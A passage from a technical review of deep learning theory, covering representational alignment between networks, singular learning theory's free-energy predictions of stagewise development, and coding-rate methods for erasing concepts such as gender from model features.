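The gradient of the second layer depends on the size of the features it receives, so the gradient-fluctuation term penalises large features, whatever weights produce them. The first layer of B can therefore shrink the second input by a factor of ten without extra penalty. Weight decay penalises the weights themselves, which splits the rescaling between the two layers and leaves part of the stretching in the hidden features.

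The difference can change which inputs are neighbours. In network A, the point (0, 0.5) is closer to the origin than (1, 0). In network B under weight decay, (0, 0.5) is 1.58 from the origin and (1, 0) is 1 away, so the order is reversed. Ziyin and colleagues prove in a companion theorem that weight decay breaks perfect alignment in deep linear networks generally.

### Other ways to lose alignment

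Changing the labels also breaks the alignment, according to Ziyin and Chuang. If network B expresses its second label in units half as large, the label and its noise both double. At the minimum of F, the second hidden feature then doubles relative to the first, although the label carries the same information. Ziyin and Chuang note that nobody has confirmed this prediction experimentally.

The theorem covers different views of the inputs with the same labels, which limits how far it applies to the Platonic hypothesis that networks converge even when their objectives differ. For example, a vision model that classifies pictures and a language model that predicts the next token don't have the same labels.

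Ziyin and Chuang list further causes of misalignment. Smooth descent without noise or finite steps preserves traces of the starting weights, so two networks with different starting points end up with different features. Training can also stop at a saddle point instead of a global minimum, or one network may receive information that the other lacks. A key step in the proof also requires that the errors remaining after training not depend on the input. This requirement is hard to meet, because a classifier usually makes larger errors on some pictures than on others.

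The gradient-fluctuation term is zero in every network that fits all its training examples exactly, so it can no longer distinguish between these solutions. Any alignment would have to develop earlier in training.

### Alignment in experiments

Ziyin and colleagues trained two six-layer networks on MNIST, using a random matrix to mix the pixels of the images given to the second. They measured alignment by the cosine similarity between kernels. Every hidden layer of one network became almost perfectly aligned with every hidden layer of the other, in both linear and tanh networks. Alignment with the input images was much weaker, so the networks had not simply preserved the structure of the pixels.

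These experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions. They used the Adam optimiser for only five epochs, and the MNIST labels are not a linear function of the pixels plus independent noise. The results suggest that alignment is more common than the theorem guarantees, but they don't identify its cause. Neural collapse could contribute in the later layers, because its arrangement of equally separated classes is the same for every network up to rotation and scale.

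A second experiment tested the proposed cause more directly by varying weight decay. Pairs of two-layer ReLU networks, again given different views of the inputs, learned from labels produced by a third network. Alignment did not depend on the batch size, and it disappeared under strong weight decay, as the theory predicts. Alignment also followed the gradient-fluctuation term more closely than it followed the loss. Strong weight decay can also change the function a network learns, so the best comparison would use networks that fit the labels equally well.

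Ziyin and colleagues also compared vision transformers of different sizes that others had trained on ImageNet. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which subtracts the average feature vector and then calculates the cosine similarity between the two layers' kernels. Scores between layers of different models were clearly positive, and later layers agreed more than early ones.

However, the measurement used only 300 images at a time, and the smaller model has 768 features. Two sets of 300 random vectors with 768 entries each would have a CKA of about 0.7. Trained features vary in fewer independent directions, so their chance score is lower, but a positive score alone is still weak evidence of what the networks share.

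### A prediction about sharpness

Many researchers have argued that SGD tends to find flat minima, where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss. Others have observed progressive sharpening, in which the curvature of the loss increases during training. Ziyin and colleagues attribute both to the entropic force and predict that how unevenly the label noise is distributed determines which one occurs.

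Ziyin and colleagues calculated the total curvature for a two-layer linear network. Suppose the network has to reproduce two independent inputs of equal variance as its two outputs. With equal noise in both labels, the entropic force selects the flattest solution. If the noise variance of one label is 100 times that of the other, their formula gives 2.3 times the lowest possible curvature. A ratio of 10,000 to 1 gives about 18 times the minimum. They suggest that this could matter for language models, because some words are much easier to predict than others.

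In experiments with a small linear network, more uneven noise led to sharper solutions, and the theory predicted the settings at which training would reach its stability limit, where the learning rate times the largest curvature is about 2. A ReLU network showed the same trend with uneven noise. But in one run that ended in a sharper solution, curvature and the gradient-fluctuation term eventually rose together. The first-order theory cannot explain this, and Ziyin and colleagues attribute it to higher-order effects of the learning rate.

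The stability limit also restricts alignment. Scaling the inputs changes the curvature but not the aligned features. If the inputs are scaled very unevenly, the aligned solution may be too sharp for SGD to reach at the chosen learning rate. Two networks trained on different views of the data could then stop short of alignment at different points.

### Better measurements of similarity

In 2026, several groups asked whether the reported convergence of large models was partly an effect of how researchers had measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two sources of bias, network width and depth. When the number of inputs is fixed, CKA rises with width, the number of features, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare all pairs of layers and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more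 chances of a high score by luck.

Their correction shuffles the inputs of one network so that, for example, every picture gets a random caption. They repeat the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. The score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed becomes the new zero, and a perfect match still scores 1. If that threshold is 0.3, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.2/0.7, or 0.29.

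Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures and captions. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. In a sample of this size, unrelated networks would share about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours, so the 16% overlap that Huh and colleagues reported is low but far above chance.

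They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

Even if the networks' representations are genuinely similar, the philosophical claim about reality needs more support. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from the fact that models converge, and warns that a spurious correlation may be mistaken for genuine representation. In the theorem about linear networks, for example, the aligned features depend on the statistics of the training data, so two networks trained on data with the same misleading correlation can represent it in the same way.

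Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute the conclusion that global similarity stops growing. They show that correcting the maximum similarity over layers for chance can itself remove a trend, because the chance level rises as features spread over more directions. For one family of language models, the correction changed the trend of CKA with model size from positive (0.68) to negative (−0.85). They could predict this drop from the features of individual models. When they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its original sign. They consider the question of global convergence open.

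*Back into Plato's Cave*, another 2026 study, found that neighbour overlap collapses in larger collections of inputs. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to a change in what the score measures. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.01% of 100,000, so the larger test requires agreement about much finer differences. When Shi and colleagues set the number of neighbours to a fixed share of the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable in several tests.

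### Neighbours agree more than distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important distinction is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. To measure relations globally, the researchers connected all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links, a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links two models shared. This overlap generally increased with model capacity, as neighbour overlap did, and it remained after the correction for chance.

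Next, You and colleagues counted a shared link fully only if it had the same relative length in both models. In their moderate setting, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to less than one ten-thousandth. As they made the requirement stricter, the scores fell and the trend with model capacity flattened.

The evidence for global agreement is weaker than it seems, because every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models were of this kind. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour comparison. The other shared links were more numerous than expected by chance, but there was no established trend with model size.

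These findings are hard to reconcile with the perfect form of the entropic-force theory. If two networks differ only by a rotation and a scale factor, all their relative distances match, but large models match least on distances. Under the theory, the mismatch could come from weight decay, different labels or any of the other causes that Ziyin and Chuang list. Until the theory predicts how much misalignment a given combination of settings should produce, a low alignment score for a large model neither confirms nor refutes it.

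The training objective may explain why separately trained networks agree more on which inputs are neighbours than on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call this the key open question. In a simplified model of contrastive learning, Shi and colleagues prove that networks with different contrastive objectives learn the same underlying relation but pass it through different increasing functions. With enough data, the networks agree on which of two distances is larger but not on the distances themselves. In a linear network that reconstructs its input, by contrast, whether distances agree from run to run depends on the training procedure. Experiments on both simplified models confirmed the main predictions, but several predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the assumptions.

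## Can free energy predict when a network reorganises what it has learned?

The entropic force described by Ziyin and colleagues mainly selects among solutions with the same loss. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, also compares solutions with different losses. It predicts how much data a learner needs before it switches from a simple solution to a more complex, more accurate one.

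The learner in this theory follows Bayes' rule, keeping a probability for every setting of the weights instead of choosing one. The starting probabilities are called the prior. After n training examples, the learner multiplies each prior probability by exp(−nL), where L is that setting's average loss on the examples, and rescales the results to add up to one. These new probabilities, called the posterior, form a Boltzmann distribution with the loss as energy and 1/n as temperature, so adding data lowers the temperature.

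The free energy F of a region of weights is minus the logarithm of its total probability before the rescaling, so the region with the lowest F holds most of the posterior. For the region around a local minimum with loss L, Watanabe's formula is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where λ is the local learning coefficient. The full formula also contains a constant, which depends partly on the prior, and a term that grows only with ln ln n.

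### What λ measures

In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) define λ using the volume of settings that lie near a minimum and have a loss within ε of the lowest. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ. If the loss is w², these settings form an interval of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. Each further direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½, one in which it rises like w⁴ adds ¼, and one in which it stays flat adds nothing. The earlier network with two weights, which fits best anywhere on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, therefore has λ = ½.

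Halving the tolerance ε requires about λ more bits to specify the weights. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that a rough description of its weights is enough. This may not match what a person would call simple. In a discussion of *My criticism of singular learning theory*, one commenter was unsure which of two functions had the lower λ, even in a 15-parameter model that learns fourth-degree polynomials.

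The term λ ln n follows from the same volume. After n examples, the posterior gives little probability to settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n. The remaining settings have a volume of about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of this volume is λ ln n.

### When the complex solution takes over

Suppose a network can solve a task in two ways. A simple solution has L = 0.02 and λ = 5, and an exact but complex one has L = 0 and λ = 50.

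| Samples, n | F of the simple solution | F of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55 | 345 |
| 10,000 | 246 | 461 |
| 22,500 | 500 | 501 |
| 50,000 | 1,054 | 541 |

The curves cross at about 22,500 samples. With less data, the small errors of the simple solution add less to F than the precision that the complex one requires. The switch is abrupt because the odds are the exponential of the difference in F. Within about 500 samples, they go from about 90 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to about 90 to 1 in favour of the complex one.

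The theory thus predicts that a Bayesian learner's internal structure changes in stages, each trading simplicity for accuracy. If one solution has both lower loss and lower λ than another, it has lower free energy at every n, ignoring the constants, so the learner should never start with the other solution and switch to this one later. When two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with lower λ, by odds that grow with n. *Patterning* (2026) uses this to compare algorithms that perform a task equally well.

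The predicted crossing depends on having the right λ. If the complex solution had a λ of 60 instead of 50, the switch would come at about 28,200 samples.

### Estimating λ

Mathematicians know the exact λ for only a few kinds of model. For other networks, Lau and colleagues estimate it with a method that amounts to equipartition. At temperature T, the average excess loss is ½T for each quadratic direction, or λT in total. They therefore let the weights jitter around their trained values at T = (ln n)/n, measure how much the average loss rises, and divide by T.

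The jitter comes from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise of a chosen strength to each gradient step. A pull towards the trained weights keeps the sampler near them. The estimates were accurate in deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where exact values are available.

No exact value of λ is available for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so Lau and colleagues could only compare estimates. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave lower estimates of λ and better test accuracy, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. Higher learning rates and smaller batches also raise the effective temperature of SGD, and a higher temperature should favour regions with more volume.

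The estimate can go wrong, for example, when the sampler moves to a different solution with a lower loss. The average loss then falls, and the estimate can even be negative. A smaller step size helps, but then the sampler needs more steps, so researchers tune the settings for each model. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes trying many step sizes and looking for a range over which the estimate hardly changes. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 for five experiments.

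A stable estimate of λ can still be wrong. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell whether the sampler has converged without a known λ. Its exact method covers only polynomials in two variables. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports signs that such samplers may never converge over the whole posterior. They still recover useful local information, but nobody has a theoretical explanation for why.

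### From pentagon to hexagon

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the formula on a network with only 18 adjustable numbers. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. The network has to reproduce six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, after passing them through two hidden units. Each input corresponds to an arrow in a plane. In one solution, five arrows form a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, all six form a hexagon.

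The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and an exact λ of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and an exact λ of 8.5. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because it fixes three more numbers (the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias), each of which adds ½.

With a constant calculated from the prior, the formula predicts a switch at 601 samples. Without the constant, it predicts about 445, so the smaller terms matter at this scale. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each of many sizes, and the hexagon became dominant between 600 and 700 samples. They did not fit the prediction to these results, which makes this an unusually strict test. However, the paper's probability model contains a factor of ½ that the loss leaves out, and it is unclear whether the sampler included it. If it did, the formula would predict a switch at about 1,320 samples.

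Chen and colleagues also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 samples, starting near a square. In the runs that changed structure, the loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. The flat levels matched the losses of known polygons, and the estimated λ rose at every drop, a pattern they call "opposing staircases".

But Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, which is the switch the posterior makes. According to the formula, the hexagon is more than 1,000 times as probable as the pentagon under the posterior for 1,000 samples. They suggest that such regions may be far apart or separated by high barriers, or that the move is possible but very unlikely at any given step.

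They therefore propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Whenever training moves a network from one solution to another, the posterior should make the same switch at some number of samples. Their analysis supports this for most of the changes they saw and is inconclusive for two. Murfet, one of the paper's authors, points out that with enough data, the only real obstacle to a matching Bayesian switch is λ failing to rise. So the hypothesis mainly predicts that λ rises when the loss drops, and it doesn't predict when either will happen.

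### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such stages in two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million weights and two layers of attention. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input.

Nobody knows the possible solutions of these networks in advance, so the formula could not supply a date for any switch. Hoogland and colleagues instead estimated λ throughout training and placed a boundary wherever its curve levelled off. Then they searched for changes within each stage. For the language model they found the following:

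| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some attention heads began to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Induction heads let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" has occurred, they help the model predict "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears.

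The boundaries were chosen from λ alone, and other random starts gave similar ones, so their match with changes in the network is more than an after-the-fact interpretation of the curve. However, the changes to look for in each stage were chosen afterwards, and earlier work had already found induction heads in this kind of model. Changes also crossed the boundaries, since the heads that later formed the induction circuit had started to exchange information during the second stage. The word "drives" in the title implies that the geometry causes development, but the discussion leaves establishing a causal connection to future work.

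The stages in which λ fell are the hardest for the theory to explain. They occurred between steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model, and between steps 40,000 and 320,000 in the regression model, where many of the weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero and the model performed worse on unusually large inputs. A fall in λ at constant loss lowers the free energy, but a Bayesian learner would have preferred the simpler solution all along, so its late arrival suggests that training was far from equilibrium. Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation of these stages an open problem.

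### Predictions and tests since 2025

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the formula to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. Regret, the shortfall from the highest possible average reward, replaces the loss. The formula qualitatively predicts that training should go from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

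They tested it with an agent that searches a grid for a piece of cheese. The cheese lay in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the others. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. Then it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese, wherever that was. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated λ rose sharply. The theory predicted the order of the stages, but not their number or timing.

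*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) derives a more specific prediction, that a training example's influence on the model peaks at the transitions between stages. This prediction is useful because it could fail even if loss and λ change in perfectly distinct steps. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies λ to grokking, in which a network begins to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data.

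Researchers have also applied λ and related measures to larger models, including language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and a reward model with 9 billion, according to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). At that scale, nobody had independently identified a mechanism to check the results against.

Ji and colleagues ran such a check on Pythia-1B, a language model with about one billion weights, using a task in which the model has to close nested brackets correctly. They first found the circuit responsible by intervening on parts of the network, without using λ. They then measured the local geometry of all 144 attention heads and other blocks at 154 points during training.

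Changes in a component's total curvature followed changes in its effect on the task, with a median rank correlation of 0.51, but this largely reflected a trend across the whole model. A count of tightly constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to individual components. It followed changes in their effects across the network, but not the continued growth of a component already in the circuit.

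They also found a serious problem with the usual sampler. With standard settings, it moved each weight by several times its normal size and so changed the model's predictions. With a pull strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the pull and not the loss.

Near the trained weights, where the loss is approximately quadratic, Ji and colleagues show that the estimate of λ is

½ Σ xᵢ/(1 + xᵢ),

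where xᵢ is the curvature in direction i multiplied by two sampler settings, the inverse temperature and the squared distance it may wander. A direction with x = 9 counts as 0.45 and one with x = 0.1 as 0.05. The expression is also the slope of the coding rate's ½ log₂(1 + x), plotted against log₂ x. Both formulas thus count the directions that stand out at a chosen precision, one for weights and the other for features.

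If this approximation is good, λ adds little to ordinary measures of curvature. Hoogland and colleagues had argued the opposite, because curvature statistics did not show clear stage boundaries in their regression model. The two results concern different models and different ways of summarising curvature, so they don't settle whether λ adds much. A fair comparison would test λ against the soft count above in both models.

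*Timaeus in 2024*, a review by the research organisation behind much of this work, states that the organisation's papers "verify key predictions" of the theory. For networks trained by SGD, the tests described here confirm the order of changes more than their timing. The prediction of 601 samples was for a Bayesian learner with 18 parameters.

### Does SGD follow the posterior?

Supporters of the theory accept that most of its results concern Bayesian learning. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) acknowledges that SGD does not necessarily find the weights with the highest posterior probability, but considers the theory a useful guide in practice. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls it "likely false" that training real networks samples from the posterior. Langevin dynamics would do so only after an unrealistically long time, and SGD also departs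 from the posterior on small scales. Another critic, in *My impression of singular learning theory*, understands why SGD might drift into broad basins but sees no mechanism that would draw it to the special points where the theory says volume concentrates.

The toy experiment's training set had 1,000 samples throughout. The posterior stayed the same while SGD moved from one polygon to the next, so a crossing of two free-energy curves cannot have triggered those moves. Their order could also be explained without a posterior, since deep linear networks move from one saddle point of the loss to another and learn more complex approximations as they go. Opposing staircases are therefore weak evidence for free energy in particular. The analogy is closer for language models, which see new text as training proceeds, but the theory gives no way to convert training steps into the n of the formula.

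One reply is to use the theory only locally. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a proposal to treat the neighbourhoods along a training path as separate models inside one Bayesian model. λ then describes the neighbourhood the network is in at each moment, regardless of how it got there. This justifies measuring λ during training, but it means abandoning the claim that the posterior determines how the network changes next.

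In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to connect the two kinds of learning directly. They model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which the weights pass easily through some regions and hardly at all through others. They conclude that, under reasonable training settings, SGD settles locally into a version of the posterior at a different temperature, restricted to the regions it can reach, and they report experimental support. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they add that this settled state may not exist.

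The restriction to regions the weights can reach may matter more than the posterior itself. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), which presents a separate Bayesian theory, explains that the result depends on the order of two limits, training time going to infinity and noise going to zero. If training continues indefinitely with a small amount of noise, the weights can eventually cross every barrier and find the region with the lowest free energy. If the noise vanishes first, they stay in whichever valley they entered, however long training lasts.

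Some doubts apply even to Bayesian learners. Watanabe's formula holds for large n, and real training sets may be too small for the smaller terms to be negligible. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the theory fails for networks that learn modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face), where mean-field theory, a different method from physics, gives exact predictions that experiments have confirmed.

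The toy model would allow a direct test of how far SGD follows free energy. One could train many copies on datasets of 200 to 2,000 samples, starting half of them near the pentagon and half near the hexagon, with enough noise and time for some to switch. If free energy determines the outcome, the share that end as hexagons should jump near the predicted number of samples, whichever shape they started near. If most copies keep their starting shape, barriers determine the outcome, and comparing free energies would not predict when SGD reorganises the network.

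## What have these theories been used to change or detect in models?

The coding rate is easier to use in practice than free energy, because researchers can compute it from a sample of features and train a network to raise or lower it. They have used it to delete information from features and to design language models whose parts are easier to interpret. It can also be used to score how unusual an input is. In each case a simpler method might work as well, so a good result supports the theory only if the experiment rules that out.

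### Removing gender or race from features

Concept erasure removes one concept from a model's feature vectors and keeps everything else. For example, a company that uses a language model to turn job applications into feature vectors may want to sort the applications without regard to gender. It can pass the vectors through a second network that removes gender. To check the result, researchers train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict gender from the edited vectors. If the erasure has worked, the probe does no better than always guessing the more common gender.

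Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, turned MCR² around for this purpose. MCR² packs the features of each class together so that the class is easy to recognise. Their method, FaRM, treats the genders as classes and spreads the features of each one out. A small network edits the features and rescales every vector to the same length. Training then raises

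R + R_c,

where R is the coding rate of all the edited features and R_c is the average rate of the two genders coded separately. Raising R_c makes the vectors within each gender as different from one another as possible, so that similarity no longer indicates gender. Raising R is meant to preserve the remaining information.

If the designers know what task the features are for, FaRM can instead train the language model itself on that task, with the rate reduction ΔR = R − R_c as a penalty to make the two groups overlap. The task loss is essential. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi minimised ΔR alone on word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to 49.8%, but the vectors also shrank from 300 dimensions to 2, losing almost all their other information.

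They tested the first version on short biographies of people in 28 professions, on tweets, and on GloVe, a collection of word vectors. For the tweets, the concept was race, with dialect as a proxy, and the task was to classify each tweet as happy or sad. The main baseline was INLP, which repeatedly finds the directions a linear classifier would use to predict the concept and removes them. The table gives the accuracy of nonlinear probes in percent.

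| What the probe predicts | Original features | INLP | FaRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from biographies (BERT) | 99.6 | 94.9 | 55.6 |
| Profession, from the same features | 80.9 | 77.8 | 55.8 |
| Race, from tweets (DeepMoji) | 87.7 | 69.5 | 54.2 |
| Sentiment, from the same features | 75.5 | 75.1 | 74.8 |
| Gender, from word vectors (GloVe) | 100.0 | 86.3 | 53.9 |

Always guessing the more common gender in the biographies is right 53.9% of the time, so FaRM came close to complete erasure by this measure. It barely reduced task accuracy on the tweets but lowered profession accuracy on the biographies by 25 percentage points, which Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi attribute to the correlation between gender and profession. The edited word vectors also lost some meaning. The correlation between their similarities and human judgements of word pairs fell from 0.695 to 0.503 on one standard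 test, and accuracy in classifying film reviews fell from 80.9% to 74.6%.

In the table's data, each dialect made up the same share of happy tweets as of sad ones. When 60% of the happy tweets and 40% of the sad ones came from one dialect, the probe could still identify race 69.9% of the time after erasure. FaRM also depends on correct labels for the concept it erases. It left more gender information in the word vectors as the share of wrong gender labels rose, unlike the MCR² classifiers that resisted wrong labels.

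Training the language model with the ΔR penalty gave mixed results. On the sentiment task, it reduced the probe's lead over guessing from 18.4 points to 0.2 (measured by F1, which combines precision and recall), while the task score fell from 76.9 to 73.2. On the biographies, it reduced the lead only from 8.3 to 7.4, while adversarial training, an older method, reduced it to 3.1. FaRM did better than adversarial training at removing two concepts at once. For combinations of age and gender, the probe's lead was 9.1 points after adversarial training, compared with 0.7 and 0 after the two versions of FaRM.

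### A perfect score with nothing erased

The objective can reach its maximum while gender remains completely readable. Reversing a feature vector from z to −z leaves every coding rate unchanged, as with two collapsed classes at opposite points. A network could therefore encode gender in the signs of the vectors without affecting R or R_c.

For example, suppose the women's feature vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the men's are (−1, 0) and (0, −1), with all four equally common. With ε² = 0.5, R and R_c are both 1.58 bits, the maximum for unit vectors in two dimensions, and ΔR is zero. Both versions of FaRM therefore give this arrangement the best possible rate score, even though adding a vector's two coordinates always reveals the gender, since the sum is 1 for women and −1 for men.

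A linear method would solve this case completely. LEACE, a common linear method, makes the smallest change to the features that stops every linear classifier from doing better than a constant guess. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), it rescales the features so that they vary equally in all directions, then removes at most one direction for a single yes-or-no concept. Here it would remove the diagonal along which the sum varies, leaving the features of women and men identical.

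LEACE has the opposite weakness. If the women's features are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the men's are (0, 1) and (0, −1), no straight line separates the genders, and LEACE changes nothing. A nonlinear probe can separate them by checking which feature is zero. This time ΔR is 0.42 bits, so minimising it would reduce this difference between the groups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that even LEACE's linear guarantee covers only the data used to fit it.

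Since a perfect rate score does not imply erasure, the low probe accuracies must depend partly on the editing network and how it was trained. Probes can also miss information that a better probe would find. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tried several nonlinear probes on each set of features and reported the highest accuracy. Their baselines included FaRM and its successor, described below. With frozen BERT features and no task labels, the best baseline still left the probe 8 points above chance on the biographies, and 9 and 12 points above on two tasks with tweets. This suggests that some of FaRM's apparent success in 2022 was due to a weak probe. On features from GPT-2, both rate-based methods reduced profession accuracy to near chance.

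### A version for ages, ratings and other concepts

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, extended the method to concepts that do not divide people into groups. Their method, KRaM, uses a table K with an entry for every pair of examples. The entry is high if the two have similar values of the concept, such as similar ages. With the n feature vectors as the rows of Z, the kernelised rate is

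R(Z|K) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/nε²) ZZᵀ ⊙ K),

where ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. For a concept with two groups, K is 1 for pairs from the same group and 0 for all others, so the formula again measures how widely each group spreads.

Training on this rate alone would also expand the whole set of features, and the groups could grow while staying apart. KRaM therefore maximises

R(Z|K) − λ|R(Z) − b|,

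where b is the rate of the original features. The second term keeps the total volume roughly constant, which is meant to make the groups spread into each other. Reversing any vector still leaves the score unchanged, because it only swaps signs in matching rows and columns of the matrix, which does not affect the determinant.

For ordinary groups, KRaM hardly improved on FaRM. The gender probe on word vectors reached 52.6%, compared with 53.9% for FaRM. On the tweets, race accuracy was 54.0%, compared with 54.2%, and sentiment accuracy was 2.4 points lower. (The 2023 paper describes these tweet features as coming from BERT, but its figures for the earlier methods are identical to those for DeepMoji.) The same objective with a linear editing function left gender accuracy at 67.0% and race accuracy at 67.5%, so much of the erasure depended on the network's flexibility.

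KRaM was more useful for concepts measured on a scale. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used it to remove information from GPT-3.5 features about how strongly online comments referred to various religions. Accuracy in detecting toxic comments fell only from 93.2% to 92.1%, while the error in predicting the religion scores was up to 76% higher than with the best baseline. In data on crime in American communities, the squared error in predicting the African American share of the population rose from 0.030 to 0.104. The error with random features was 0.251, so much of the information remained.

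The best evidence that the coding rate itself helps comes from a comparison with estimates of mutual information. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used four such estimators to train networks to keep information about the input word vectors while removing information about gender. One estimator lowered the accuracy of predicting gender to 50.2%, but the correlation with human similarity judgements dropped from 0.70 to 0.10, whereas with KRaM it dropped to 0.48. They suspect that the estimators did badly because, unlike the coding rate, they have parameters of their own, which must be trained at the same time as the editing network.

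This advantage comes from the log-determinant formula and doesn't depend on interpreting it in bits. The precision ε acts here as a smoothing constant, and the theorem about perpendicular classes isn't used, since erasure aims for the opposite arrangement. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) shows that KRaM's objective is a special case of a broader criterion, with one term for erasure and another for preserving the original rate. Replacing the log-determinant with a simpler penalty on differences between the groups' covariances would show how much the choice of formula matters.

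### Erasure without a coding rate

Newer methods do better with other objectives. Akbari and colleagues use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares the similarities between examples in two sets of data. With a suitable choice of similarity, HSIC is zero only if the features and the concept are statistically independent, so it has no loophole like the one with signs. Their method trains a sequence of networks, each of which removes a little more of the concept. At each level of erasure, it kept task accuracy higher than every baseline did. When given profession labels, it removed gender from DeepSeek-LLM-7B features with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between erasure and accuracy reflects how a particular model entangles the two concepts, and may not be inherent in the world.

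Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, combine HSIC with a different way of preserving information. A decoder receives the edited features and the person's gender and has to rebuild the original features, so the edited features must keep everything except gender. On the BERT biographies, profession accuracy was about 74% when the gender probe's accuracy was about 56%. FaRM had 55.8% profession accuracy at almost the same gender accuracy. The two methods' results come from different papers with different probes, but FaRM also did worse in Simai and colleagues' own comparison.

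They prove that perfect reconstruction together with exact independence removes the concept and keeps all other information. The proof assumes that the other information is independent of the concept, which is not true of gender and profession. Training also does not guarantee that a network meets either condition. Still, meeting both conditions implies erasure, which a perfect coding-rate score does not.

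The decoder can also change what a language model writes. Simai and colleagues trained it on the final-layer features of Qwen2.5-7B and used it to move each feature vector from "toxic" to "non-toxic" as the model generated text. The average toxicity of the text fell from 0.163 to 0.074. A simpler method, which adds a fixed vector to the features, reached 0.076 but made the text somewhat less fluent. KRaM and the first version of FaRM instead remove information from a copy of the features for use by another program, so the language model that produced the features still has that information and can use it.

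### Outlines of objects in attention maps

The theories have also been applied to interpretability. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) showed that CRATE, the transformer derived from sparse rate reduction, learned to outline objects when trained only to classify images. Like other vision transformers, CRATE adds an extra token to the image patches and classifies the image from that token's features. An attention map shades each patch by the weight it receives from this token. In CRATE's maps, the shaded patches often covered one object or one part of an object.

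Earlier researchers had seen such maps in standard vision transformers trained with DINO, which uses no labels, but not in those trained to classify. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues also compared CRATE with a standard transformer trained on the same task, using MaskCut, an automatic method that groups patches by the similarity of their features. CRATE's features outlined and located objects better.

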